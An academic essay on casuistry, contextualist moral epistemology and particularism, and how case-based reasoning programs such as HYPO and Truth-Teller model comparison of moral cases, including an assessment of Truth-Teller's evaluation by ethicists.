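# Case-Based Reasoning as a Model of Contextualist Moral Judgement, and the Limits of Encoding Ethics Through Precedent

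## Casuistry and case-based reasoning

Casuistry is moral reasoning that settles a new case by comparing it with cases whose verdict is already clear. Case-based reasoning (CBR) is an artificial intelligence method that solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases, reusing and revising their solutions, and storing the result. Lawyers and Catholic confessors developed casuistry over many centuries, while CBR dates from the 1980s. In the 1990s, computer scientists began to write ethics programs with the casuists' procedure in mind. The limits of such programs matter to contextualists, who hold that moral justification starts from judgements settled in a given context and needs no general theory first.

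Casuists reason from a clear case, called the paradigm case, to a new or disputed one, called the problem case. In hospital medicine, for example, doctors have no duty to keep a ventilator running once they establish that a patient's brain has died, because nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. *Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001) describes a series of cases by the bioethicist Albert Jonsen that begins with this one. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are alive but show no awareness, and then patients with diminished mental capacity. Agreement declines along the series because each step removes something that made the first case clear.

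Tallmon also describes a decision that belongs somewhere on this line. A ventilator was keeping alive a man with a terminal heart condition. The tube troubled him so much that the doctors had to sedate him heavily, and an earlier attempt to wean him off the machine had ended in cardiac arrest. His wife had to choose between prolonging his life under sedation and letting him have a few days awake, able to talk to his family. He was not dead, so the verdict on the brain-dead patient does not automatically apply. He also had wishes, which his family might know. But the case resembles the paradigm in that the ventilator was sustaining very little that he could experience. After talking with her son, his wife concluded that he would choose to stop: "he's not really living, he's just existing." A casuist would defend the decision by spelling out the likeness and the differences, and how much each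 matters here.

### From Roman law to the hospital

Gábriš (2019) explains in *Systematic versus Casuistic Approach to Law* that Roman jurists mostly had no predefined general standards. They looked for the most fitting solution to a specific problem, and rules came afterwards. In the Middle Ages the practice moved into moral theology. Scripture covered only a fraction of the things people did, and a priest hearing confession had to decide whether an act was a sin and how much penance it deserved. Manuals for confessors collected the answers. Gábriš dates the era of high casuistry from the *Handbook for Confessors and Penitents* by the sixteenth-century canon lawyer Martín de Azpilcueta to Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57. Its chief promoters were Jesuits, who were trained in logic and disputation, though Protestants later wrote casuistry of their own.

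Pascal's letters attacked the Jesuit casuists and did lasting damage to their reputation. One of his targets was probabilism, the doctrine that a person may follow a moral opinion supported by respectable arguments even when the stricter opinion has better ones. Enlightenment critics accused casuists of being able to pardon even murder by subtle argument, and the word "casuistry" still suggests sophistry. The casuists were also hard to defend because, as Tallmon notes, they never explained their method. They worked directly on cases, and later readers have had to infer the method from the results.

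The revival came out of medical ethics. Philosophers who took up practical problems in the 1970s at first hoped to apply a comprehensive moral theory to them, and Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), recounts why clinicians had little use for this. They could not wait for philosophers to settle a debate that had lasted two thousand years. Even people who shared a theory could disagree about euthanasia, because they differed over the value of biological life or the likely effects of a permissive policy. A more modest approach, based on the four principles of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, did far better, but it had no ranking for when two principles conflicted. Jonsen and Toulmin (1988), in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, proposed to start from cases instead. They held that moral understanding consists first of all in recognising typical examples of cruelty or kindness,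 fairness or unfairness, which even a small child can do. The rules that casuists draw from such examples are general but not universal, and hold with certainty only in typical conditions.

Both men had seen something like this in the mid-1970s, when they served with a national commission that the US Congress had established to make recommendations about research on human subjects, including children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls that the commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. Many onlookers had expected them to disagree widely. They split only when they asked which principles justified what they had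 agreed, with the Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their particular judgements than of the principles supposedly underlying them, and that the principles served mainly to connect those judgements with each commissioner's other beliefs.

The story turns up often in introductions to casuistry, but it is fairly weak evidence of how people ordinarily reason. Braunack-Mayer (2001) points out in *Casuistry as bioethical method* that the commissioners were a select group with long experience, deciding questions that most people never face, and that Jonsen and Toulmin report only their own observations, not what the other commissioners thought they were doing. Braunack-Mayer's interviews with 15 general practitioners in South Australia partly supported the casuists. The doctors did compare a dilemma with stories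 from their own lives and practice, but often they had no clear paradigm case to compare it with.

### Jonsen's three terms and Strong's five steps

*The Abuse of Casuistry* was mostly a history. Three years later, in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen (1991) described a technique that a hospital ethicist could use. He organized it under three terms from the natural sciences: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

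Morphology is the structure of a single case. It consists of central maxims, which are short rule-like sayings such as "do no harm", and the circumstances surrounding them. In a dilemma the maxims conflict, and the first task is to find out which ones. Jonsen recommends doing this by examining the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life, and the social and economic context. Each topic leads to further questions. For instance, the analyst has to find out what the patient wants, whether the patient understands the situation, and whether anyone is applying pressure. In the ventilator case, the patient is terminally ill, an attempt to wean him off the ventilator has failed, and his preferences have to come from his wife and son. The conflict is between prolonging his life and respecting what he would have wanted from it.

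Taxonomy means placing a case in a series that begins with a paradigm, such as the series that starts from brain death. Tallmon connects the idea with the Greek *taxis*, the arrangement of soldiers for battle. The series shows how strong a presumption the paradigm creates and what considerations might outweigh it, so it serves some of the purposes that a theory would serve elsewhere.

Kinetics concerns how judgement moves as circumstances change. Tallmon compares it to one billiard ball striking another, because the certainty of the paradigm passes to the cases near it. If the doctors had found a way to keep the man comfortable and awake on the ventilator, the maxims would be the same, but most of the reason for stopping would be gone, and the case would have moved a long way from brain death. Jonsen also allows for a larger movement, in which unprecedented circumstances turn a marginal case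 into a paradigm. These judgements are exercises of what Jonsen describes as prudence, or practical reasoning, rather than calculations.

The ethicist Carson Strong offered something closer to a procedure. Jonsen compares the problem case with a single paradigm and a line-up of cases; Strong compares it with two or more paradigms that support different courses of action. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, summarise Strong's 1988 version, which runs as follows:

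1. Find the middle-level principles that bear on the situation, and the duties that come with the roles of the people in it.
2. List the courses of action open to them.
3. Work out the factors, meaning the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. Looking at other such cases helps.
4. For each course of action, find a real or hypothetical paradigm in which it would be justifiable, and name the principle that would justify it.
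5. Compare the problem case with the paradigms and decide which it is closest to, going by the factors present.

A middle-level principle, such as "respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment", is narrower than a moral theory and broader than a verdict. The two options for the man on the ventilator are to continue ventilation or to stop it. A paradigm for continuing might be a patient with pneumonia who needs a week of ventilation under sedation and will very probably recover. A paradigm for stopping might be a dying patient, awake and of sound mind, who asks the doctors to take the tube out. The man's prospects are close to those of the dying patient, but his present state is closer to that of the patient with pneumonia, since both are sedated and unable to speak. Someone has to judge which likeness matters more, and the five steps include no formula for doing so.

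### The case-based reasoning cycle

CBR came from research on human memory and problem-solving, and it assumes that similar problems tend to have similar solutions. The standard description, published by Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza in 1994, divides the work into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, restate the cycle in mathematical form for systems that run on large language models, but the outline is the same for any CBR program. The program needs a case base, a stored collection of decided cases, each recorded with its problem, solution and outcome. A hospital's case base could hold the pneumonia patient and the dying patient, for example, and the man on the ventilator would be the new problem.

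To retrieve, the program compares the new problem with each stored one, feature by feature, and adds up the results:

sim(q, P) = w₁·sim₁ + w₂·sim₂ + … + w_d·sim_d

Here q is the new problem and P a stored one. Each sim measures how alike they are on one of d features, for example from 0 to 1, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The program returns the stored cases whose total reaches a set threshold. An example with invented scores uses two features, the prospect of recovery and the patient's present state. The man scores 0.9 on recovery and 0.2 on present state when compared with the dying patient, and 0.1 and 0.9 when compared with the pneumonia patient. With a weight of 0.7 on recovery and 0.3 on present state, the dying patient is the better match, by 0.69 to 0.34. If the weights are swapped, the pneumonia patient is the better match, by 0.66 to 0.41.

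With the first set of weights, the program reuses the solution from the dying patient's case and proposes removing the ventilator. It then revises that solution, because the dying patient asked for the tube to be removed and this man cannot ask. In the revised plan, the doctors find out from his wife and son what he would have wanted, and reduce the sedation so that he can spend his remaining days with them. Finally, the program retains the case so that it will have a closer match for the next heavily sedated patient. Hatalis and colleagues add a new case to the case base only if it scores high enough on a measure of usefulness, which includes how novel the case is and how well the solution worked.

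### Interpretive reasoning and HYPO

The cycle described so far is problem-solving CBR, which produces an adapted solution, such as a treatment plan or an engineering design. Lawyers instead use old cases to argue about how to classify the dispute in front of them. Each side cites precedents, past decisions that it offers as reasons for deciding the new case the same way. In *Case-based reasoning and law*, Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) use the name interpretive CBR for programs that interpret new cases in the light of past interpretations. A problem-solving program would draw up a plan of care for the man on the ventilator, while an interpretive program would assemble the best argument that removing the tube honours a refusal of treatment and the best argument that it abandons a patient.

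This kind of program is well suited to law because Anglo-American judges must decide similar cases similarly, but the doctrine that binds them does not define similarity. Rissland and colleagues observe that what counts as similar can depend on one's viewpoint and desired outcome.

HYPO, which Kevin Ashley completed in the 1980s as doctoral research under Edwina Rissland, was the first true CBR system in law and dealt with trade secrets. Its main innovation was the dimension, which combines a recurring pattern of facts that lawyers can use to approach a dispute with knowledge of which changes in those facts help which side. One dimension covers the plaintiff's own disclosures of the supposed secret. Other things being equal, the more disclosures the plaintiff made, the weaker the claim that the secret was stolen.

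HYPO analysed a new dispute in terms of these dimensions, retrieved relevant precedents and sorted them by how closely they were on point. It chose the best cases for each side and generated an argument in three moves. The first side cites a precedent. The opponent replies by distinguishing it, pointing to a relevant difference between the precedent and the new dispute, or by citing a precedent of its own. The first side then rebuts. HYPO also varied the facts to make hypothetical cases that probed the strengths and weaknesses of each position. A successor, CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built to teach law students, worked with factors, which in these programs are features of a case that favour one side or the other. Strong uses the word "factor" more loosely, for any morally relevant difference.

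Ashley then applied the approach to ethics. McLaren and Ashley class law and practical ethics together as "weak analytic domains", in which people must justify their decisions but cannot deduce the correct answer. In either field, a reasoner can select paradigms, hypotheticals and past cases, compare them with the problem and weigh the competing arguments. McLaren and Ashley were interested in implementing Strong's procedure on a computer, partly because it involved two things that CBR had not yet modelled: comparing a problem with a paradigm in terms of the underlying principles and reasons, and attending adequately to the particular circumstances when those reasons conflict.

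Ashley and Keefer (1996), in *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, found another connection in an engineering ethics textbook that taught a casuistic method for drawing lines between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. They stressed that, for the new casuists, choosing an action follows from describing the dilemma correctly. They also acknowledged that case-based reasoning was less formalised and more controversial in ethics than in legal argument.

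The terms of casuistry correspond fairly well to those of CBR. Morphology corresponds to the format in which a program stores a case, taxonomy to retrieval and ranking, and kinetics to the reuse and revision of an old verdict. Hatalis and colleagues still cite Jonsen and Toulmin when they describe the philosophical background of CBR. McLaren and Ashley's program, Truth-Teller, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. They claimed that it supplied the kind of comparison that the fifth step of Strong's procedure requires, not that it implemented the whole procedure.

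## What contextualist ethics asks of reasoning from cases

A program can compare cases well and still not reason as a contextualist would. To judge whether it does, one has to know what contextualists want from the comparison, but the term is ambiguous. Philosophers use "contextualism" for views about when moral beliefs need justification, about method in medical ethics, and about the meaning of words such as "ought". Only the first two bear on reasoning from cases.

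### Timmons on justification

People usually justify a belief by citing another belief, and someone can then ask what justifies that one. Foundationalists end this regress with beliefs that need no support from others. Coherentists say that beliefs support one another, and deny that the regress has to end. Timmons (1996), in *Outline of a Contextualist Moral Epistemology*, proposes that it can end with "contextually basic" beliefs, which need no justification in the context at hand but might in another.

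Someone who has to defend a moral verdict will typically fall back on a general statement such as "lying is wrong", and will have nothing to say if asked to defend that. One man interviewed for *Habits of the Heart* said, "I don't know. It just is." Timmons does not think the man is being irresponsible. Responsible believers have to check the obvious ways they could be wrong, given what they already believe and what their community generally knows. If you see what looks like a goldfinch in your garden, you may normally believe that it is one. But if toy goldfinches have become a craze in the neighbourhood, you should check first, even if you haven't heard about the craze. Nobody around the man seriously doubts that lying is wrong, so he has nothing comparable to check. Timmons defends this standard on practical grounds, because people have limited time and memory and cannot gather evidence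 for everything they believe.

People can take a moral belief for granted in one context and question it in another. In what Timmons calls an engaged context, they decide what to do from inside a moral outlook. In a detached context, they examine the outlook itself, perhaps because followers of Nietzsche have argued that democratic societies produce a false moral conscience. They may then stop taking the outlook's core beliefs for granted, because they are looking for cultural and personal biases.

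In Timmons's account, basic beliefs are mostly generalisations, not cases. People learn from paradigm cases earlier, during the moral education that gives them an outlook. Timmons follows the philosopher W. D. Ross in holding that these generalisations can conflict and that no rule ranks them. A person has to judge which consideration matters more, but can still say afterwards which one was decisive.

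### Winkler on method in bioethics

Earl Winkler's contextualism opposes solving moral problems in medicine by applying a general theory from the top down. As Wong (2006) explains in *Can the Two-Level Moral Thinking Reconcile the Rivalry of Contextualism and Principled Ethics?*, Winkler argues that utilitarians cannot properly account for what a doctor owes to a particular patient, because they give everyone's interests equal weight. Kantians, he argues, recognise different moral reasons but either fix the weights of those reasons in advance or rely on intuition to vary them. He grants that the principles of autonomy, beneficence and justice are closer to medical practice, but objects that they carry the same force into every situation and leave open who has moral status, which is often the whole question in a dispute about abortion.

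Winkler wants people to work within the circumstances of the problem, drawing on traditions and professional norms but relying mainly on "the method of comparative case analysis". As they come to agree about more cases, they can reason by analogy towards modest principles, whose weight may differ from one domain to another. Winkler therefore keeps principles but puts them at the end of the process. Hoffmaster (2018), in *From applied ethics to empirical ethics to contextual ethics*, similarly objects that deduction from principles is too abstract to capture the particularity of real moral issues.

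Of these positions, Winkler's is the closest to casuistry and CBR. Wong raises a difficult question about it, taken from the philosophers L. W. Sumner and Joseph Boyle: how can anyone be confident that the agreed verdicts do more than reflect initial biases?

### Why the meaning of "ought" is a separate matter

Semantic contextualists hold that normative words have hidden parameters that the context of speech fills in. In chess, "you ought to move your bishop" refers to standards of good play, while "you ought to tell her the truth" usually refers to moral ones. Bradley (2025) suggests in *Ought, context, and why epistemologists are talking past each other* that some philosophers who seem to disagree about what justifies a belief are speaking in different contexts.

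None of this implies anything about how to reason from one case to the next. A strict utilitarian could accept all of it and still deduce verdicts from a single principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) even includes a version of the semantic view among the arguments *for* moral principles. On that argument, if every "ought" refers to some standard, then anyone who makes a moral judgement assumes that there are moral standards. Timmons does use a contextual semantics elsewhere, but there it helps him explain moral discourse without moral realism, according to the University of Arizona's summary of his book *Morality Without Foundations*.

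### Where Dancy goes further

Particularists hold that sound moral judgement does not depend on moral principles. This is a much stronger claim than that we should pay attention to circumstances, and Chappell (2005), in a review of Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that a surprising number of writers confuse the two. Timmons keeps his generalisations and Winkler hopes to arrive at some principles eventually, but Dancy thinks a good moral judge could manage without either.

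In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. Read as an absolute principle, "do not break promises" means that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall. Read as a contributory principle, it means only that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when other reasons favour it. Absolute principles are easy to attack, because two of them cannot both be true if they give opposite verdicts on the same act. Ross's principles are contributory, so they can conflict and still both be true. Dancy's case against them rests on the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another.

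### The stolen book

Berker (2013), in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, collects Dancy's favourite examples of holism, and one of them concerns a borrowed book. With names added, the argument goes like this:

1. Anna has borrowed a book from Ben. Ordinarily, the fact that she borrowed it from him is a reason to return it to him.
2. Anna discovers that Ben stole the book from a library. It is still true that she borrowed it from him.
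3. This fact now gives her no reason at all to return the book to Ben.
4. So a fact that is a reason in one case can be no reason in another, depending on the other facts.
5. If this can happen to one reason, it can happen to any.

The argument works only if Anna has *no* reason to give Ben the book. An opponent may say that she still has a reason but the library's claim outweighs it. Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, mentions that an outweighed reason sometimes leaves a person with a duty, such as a duty to compensate someone. It is hard to see what Anna would owe Ben after taking the book back to the library, so Dancy's reading seems better here. But outweighed reasons do not always leave such a duty, and Väyrynen doubts that examples alone can settle such disputes.

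The move from one reason to all reasons is more ambitious. Dancy supports it with reasons from outside morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who knows they have taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Likewise, the illegality of an act is usually a reason against it, but may be a reason for it if the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons would work differently, particularly as nobody has managed to say which reasons are the moral ones. Berker is less sure that everyone accepts holism even about belief. It is much harder to imagine a drug, or anything else, that would reverse whatever reason people have to believe that one plus two is three.

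### The generalist reply

Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, can answer that Dancy has stated only part of the reason. Anna's full reason for returning an ordinary borrowed book is that she borrowed it from its rightful owner. Ben is not the rightful owner, so in the stolen-book case this reason is absent rather than changed in force. Similarly, a promise extracted by threats may create no reason to keep it, but on this view the full reason for keeping any promise is that one made it *freely*.

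Dancy replies that the generalist confuses reasons with the conditions that enable them. A promise counts in favour of keeping it, and the absence of threats only enables the promise to do so. Berker points out that this will not persuade generalists, who deny that the extra fact is a mere enabler. They have a good case in the book example, since the owner's claim to the book is most of the reason for returning it.

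Dancy also warns that the full reason will keep growing. Each time someone finds another exception, the generalist will add another condition, until the reason includes almost every fact about the action and is useless to anyone trying to decide what to do. Berker doubts this, because he finds it difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases. Dancy can still reply that nothing guarantees the list will end. That is probably true, but it shows only that reasons need not be constant, and many of them might still be.

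Even if holism is true, particularism does not follow, because a principle can include its own exceptions, as Väyrynen explains. One example is the principle that a promise is always a reason to do what one promised, unless the promise came about through deception or duress. Dancy replies that if reasons are holistic, it would be a "cosmic accident" for them to fall into such tidy patterns. Generalists think the patterns may have a deeper explanation.

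For the builder of a case-based program, the dispute is largely about where to record the variation. Both sides agree that Anna should not simply hand the book back to Ben. A program that stores the feature "borrowed from this person" must reduce that feature's weight to zero when the book turns out to be stolen. The weight can stay the same if the stored feature is "borrowed from the rightful owner", and legal programs whose factors always favour the same side depend on fuller descriptions like this. But to write such a description, someone must have thought of ownership before Anna's case came up.

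### Five requirements

None of these philosophers wrote a specification for a computer program, but five requirements for a case-based reasoner follow from what they say:

1. It should start from settled cases.
2. It should let the weight and direction of features vary.
3. It should notice relevant features that nobody has labelled.
4. It should give reasons that others can contest.
5. It should be able to revise settled cases.

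Winkler gives the most direct support for starting from settled cases, since he expects people to agree about cases before they agree about principles. Timmons supports the idea in part. He explains why a starting point may need no defence, but his own starting points are general beliefs. His argument can be extended to cases. If nobody in a hospital seriously doubts that doctors may switch off the ventilator of a brain-dead patient, they can rely on that verdict without first proving it. Dancy does not think a judge needs paradigms. He compares moral competence with knowing the word "and", which joins two statements in some sentences but does something else in "two and two make four" or in "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand all of these uses without comparing them to a central one.

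Winkler asks only that the *weight* of variable features depend on the domain and context. For the two ventilator patients in the previous section, heavy sedation was a minor drawback for the one with pneumonia, who would wake up in a week, but a large part of the reason for stopping treatment for the man with the failing heart. Dancy adds that features can change *direction*. His example is a boy who squashes worms for fun. Pleasure normally counts in favour of an action, but Dancy thinks the boy's pleasure makes this one worse. A program that uses one set of weights for every comparison can't represent either kind of change unless its designers have built the relevant circumstances into the features.

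The demand to notice unlabelled features comes mainly from particularists. Dancy expects experienced judges to see what difference a feature makes in situations quite unlike any they have met before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with John McDowell's idea that a virtuous person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way rather than by applying universal principles. Timmons's goldfinch example supports a more modest demand, because it shows that responsible people must sometimes take account of facts they had not thought to look for. But the requirement needs some limit. If any feature could matter as much as any other, the colour of someone's shoelaces could matter as much as killing. Väyrynen reports that some particularists therefore treat certain features as default reasons, which count unless something prevents them. A reasoner needs such expectations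 and the ability to go beyond them.

All three philosophers can accept that a reasoner should give reasons, but they differ over what a reason commits a person to. Timmons thinks an expert should be able to name the considerations that decided the matter. Wong discusses R. M. Hare's reply to the contextualists, in which Hare says that every reason also brings in a universal principle. If a drug's danger to life is a reason to ban it from public sale, then drugs that endanger life ought not to be on public sale. A universal judgement can still be specific rather than general, even so detailed that only one real situation fits it, provided that the person making it would judge an exactly similar situation the same way with the roles reversed.

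A contextualist could accept Hare's principles, since they can include as much detail as anyone likes. Hare also thinks that contextualists need to explain how to tell which details are relevant, and this objection is harder to answer. Dancy would not agree that a feature must count the same way in other cases, but he expects people who disagree to do more than report how things look to them. They can point to a simpler case where the feature's role is easier to see. A similarity score of 0.69 does not show what role a feature plays, so an opponent cannot argue with it in this way.

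Timmons's detached contexts most clearly support the requirement to revise settled cases. The Georgetown dissertation *Cases and Judgments in Ethical Reasoning* (1992) reaches a similar position by examining the casuists themselves. In its model, neither case judgements nor general norms have absolute priority, so people can use either to correct the other. Dancy has less to revise, because he never treats a past verdict as fixed. He warns people of principle that "incorrigible error is the worst of all worlds", and the warning applies equally to anyone who refuses to reconsider a paradigm.

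### Relying on a case and reopening it

Starting from settled cases is difficult to combine with a willingness to revise them. A settled case is useful because people can rely on it without defending it, and it loses that use if anyone may reopen it at any moment. But if nobody may reopen it, an early mistake will influence every case that people compare with it.

Suppose a family does not accept brain death as death because the patient's heart is still beating. The doctors then cannot use the brain-dead patient as common ground. The disagreement also affects later cases in Jonsen's series. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, and part of the reasoning about them is a comparison with the brain-dead patient. Someone who gives up the verdict on the first case has to ask how much of the later reasoning depended on it.

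Timmons reduces the conflict by having people rely on a paradigm in some contexts and revise it in others. Doctors on a ward may take the paradigm for granted, while a committee reviewing the definition of death may not. This is sensible, but it leaves open when people ought to move from one context to the other, and Timmons says that answering this would require looking at particular cases in some detail. The approach also risks complacency. A belief counts as basic partly because the community has no serious doubts about it, so a community that ignores its dissenters will find little to re-examine. Timmons lists the objection that people brought up on outrageous moral beliefs might hold them responsibly. He is optimistic about answering it, but leaves the answer for another occasion.

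A reasoner who compares only cases can find that two verdicts conflict, but will find it much harder to detect an error that all the verdicts share. If the doctors in a hospital had always given too little weight to patients' refusals, each new comparison with their past decisions would support the habit. This gives some force to Sumner and Boyle's question about initial biases, and it is a good reason to include general norms, as the Georgetown model does. Contextualists can accept this if the norms also remain open to correction.

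### Whether contextualism needs precedent

Dancy does not think that past moral cases can serve as precedents as past decisions do in law. In his view, experience can inform a new judgement but cannot force or constrain it. If a feature mattered before, one should check whether it matters now rather than conclude that it must. He imagines an adolescent who has never accepted that tact is a virtue, but one day sees how important tact is in a particular situation. Afterwards the adolescent can recognise other situations that call for tact, and need not have extracted a rule from the first to do so.

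On this account, past cases serve mainly as training, and a person who has learned from them could then forget them. Timmons borrows a similar picture from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who compare moral expertise to chess, where a novice follows rules but a master just sees how to respond to a position. A program built on this model would not need a case base after training. Marcello Guarini later used a neural network to test how far a particularist could take the idea. Winkler, by contrast, needs cases that people can keep and cite, because comparing them is his main method.

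Treating moral judgement as trained perception raises difficulties. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, considers the perceptual metaphor problematic for particularists and examines an alternative centred on judgement. *On the Intersection of Casuistry and Particularism* (2000) finds a related mistake among casuists, who often seem to treat deliberation as merely a kind of perception, although at other times they make moral knowledge too rigid and systematic. If two trained observers see the same situation differently, neither can contest the other's view without giving some reason. They are then likely to bring up other cases, as Dancy allows.

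Past cases also help against special pleading. Dancy admits that one can always find *some* difference between a proposed act and a plain duty, and people who want to make an exception for themselves will look for one. When faced with a similar case, they at least have to explain why the difference matters. But they only have to answer the earlier case, and they can do that by arguing that the earlier decision was wrong.

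Holism makes it risky to ask for more than this. Väyrynen warns that if reasons vary with context, we cannot safely infer from the wrongness of breaking one promise how promises will count elsewhere. The inference is especially risky from a simplified hypothetical to a complicated real case, and many paradigms are simplified hypotheticals. Contextualists therefore have good reason to consult past cases and to explain departures from them. But for a past decision to bind a later judge who thinks it mistaken, its authority has to come from something other than the resemblance between the cases, perhaps from fairness to the people who were held to the earlier decision.

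## How programs compare one moral case with another

Two research groups have built programs that compare moral cases in more detail than a similarity score allows. Truth-Teller, which McLaren and Ashley wrote at the University of Pittsburgh, compares people's reasons for acting in two dilemmas. MoralDM, from Northwestern University, compares how choices, causes and harms are related in each case. Both programs depend heavily on the case descriptions that people give them.

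### What goes into Truth-Teller

Before Truth-Teller can compare two dilemmas, someone has to write each one out as a network of linked facts, because the program cannot read a story. The network lists the person who must decide whether to tell the truth, the person who would hear it, and anyone else the decision affects. It also records how these people are related, using a hierarchy of about 80 relationship types. These range from specific types, such as family and commercial relationships, to more abstract ones, such as relationships of high trust or authority.

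The possible actions come next. They always include telling the truth and either lying or keeping silent, and some cases have a further option. For example, Rick, who knows that his father is having an affair, could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother.

Each action has reasons attached to it. A second hierarchy sorts these reasons under four general kinds: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these kinds on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. For each reason, the program also records how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether it is principled, meaning that some ethical principle supports it.

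McLaren and Ashley illustrate the program with two cases. In the first, Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the second, Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

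Victor's description contains four reasons for telling the truth. The client has a right to information about the service, has a right to know about Victor's inexperience, might be harmed by not knowing, and might reward his honesty with goodwill. His reasons for keeping quiet are money and professional status. Terry has two reasons for telling the truth. The rules of a game should be followed, and he should set the children an example of honesty. His reasons against telling it are the team's competitive advantage and the distress the truth would cause Sammie.

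### From two descriptions to an argument

The program works in four phases: alignment, qualification, marshalling and interpretation. In the alignment phase, it pairs reasons that are identical or belong to the same general kind. For example, it links Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience with the age rules of a children's league because both come under fairness. Terry's reason about setting an example to children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

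In the qualification phase, it works out how strong the reasons are. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience gets high ratings for trust and duty, because clients depend on their professional advisers. Terry's reason for following the rules gets only average ratings, because a coach does not usually have a relationship of high trust with the players on other teams. Both reasons are altruistic and principled. To compare them, the program uses this rule:

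*Reason X is stronger than reason Y if X is more critical, or if X is ahead of Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and behind on none of them.*

Fairness is therefore a stronger reason for Victor than for Terry. The rule has no weights, so it cannot trade one quality against another. If the stakes are equal and one reason involves more trust while the other is more altruistic, neither counts as stronger.

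In the marshalling phase, the program identifies the type of comparison and selects the material for it. It treats two dilemmas as comparable if they share reasons on both sides, or if the possible consequences are critical in both. If they share reasons for only one of the actions, it compares those reasons. It classes dilemmas as incomparable if they have no similar reasons for similar actions, or if the consequences are far more serious in one than in the other. The Victor and Terry cases share fairness as a reason for telling the truth and benefit as a reason for silence, so the program starts with these similarities and then looks for differences in how well each case supports telling the truth.

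In the interpretation phase, the program turns this material into English, using a different outline for each kind of comparison. The text about Victor and Terry gives reasons why each man might have the stronger basis for telling the truth. Victor's reason is the trust between him and his client. Terry's are that children may follow his example, that the advantage his team would lose is probably small, and that his reasons for honesty are all principled and unselfish, whereas Victor may be hoping for goodwill. The program does not decide between these arguments or advise either man.

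The point about goodwill is doubtful. Victor's client has the same right to know about his inexperience whether or not honesty is good for business. A selfish motive may make Victor less admirable, but it does not weaken his other reasons for telling the truth.

The program produces a very different comparison when it pairs Victor with Josh, who meets a murderer he recognises from the newspaper. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives and wants to know where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives. The program reports that the dilemmas are difficult to compare because Judy's life depends on Josh's decision and nothing so serious depends on Victor's. It then lists Josh's reasons for not telling the truth and Victor's less critical reasons for and against telling it.

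That warning is sensible, but a casuist could learn more from comparing these two cases. Josh's case is an especially clear example of justified concealment. The threat to Judy's life justifies it, and Victor has no such excuse. Strong's procedure, which McLaren and Ashley had in mind, relies on paradigms like this for each course of action. Paradigms are often more extreme than the problems they help solve, so a program that rejects cases as too extreme will lose some of the most useful comparisons.

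### What the ethicists thought

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The graders first received 20 comparisons the program had made between randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two written by a medical ethics graduate student and a law professor. They knew people had written some of the texts, but not which or how many. Afterwards they gave a single set of marks to five comparisons between Victor and other people, including Terry and Josh.

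| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 program texts about Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

These averages cannot rank the program against people. The graders scored only two human texts, which is far too few, particularly as they disagreed with each other about many of the comparisons and liked one human text much better than the other. The preferred text averaged about 9 on every measure, while two of the program's texts scored higher than the other human text on all three. The people and the program also compared different pairs of cases, and some pairs may be easier to write about. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both problems and say that a proper test of the program against people would have been premature. They wanted to know whether the program was roughly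 within the human range and how to improve it.

McLaren and Ashley think the graders gave the Victor comparisons higher marks because they could see the program responding to a change of context. This may be right, but the graders were also marking a set instead of individual texts, and the difference in marks is small. The panel was also not entirely independent. The five people McLaren and Ashley thank for taking part include Carson Strong himself and Matthew Keefer, with whom Ashley published a study the following year.

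The graders' written criticisms are more informative than their marks. Several questioned the program's abstract matches, and one did not see why it should connect professional status with financial gain under "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley wondered whether a narrower heading, such as selfish job benefits, would be better, or whether people usually look for exact matches when they think about ethics.

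Several graders also criticized the lack of "what if" reasoning. Truth-Teller takes each description as fixed, but someone advising Victor would want to ask whether he should disclose something different if he were working with an experienced colleague, or if the client had chosen him because he was cheap. Ashley's earlier legal program, HYPO, could vary the facts of a dispute, and McLaren and Ashley considered borrowing its approach.

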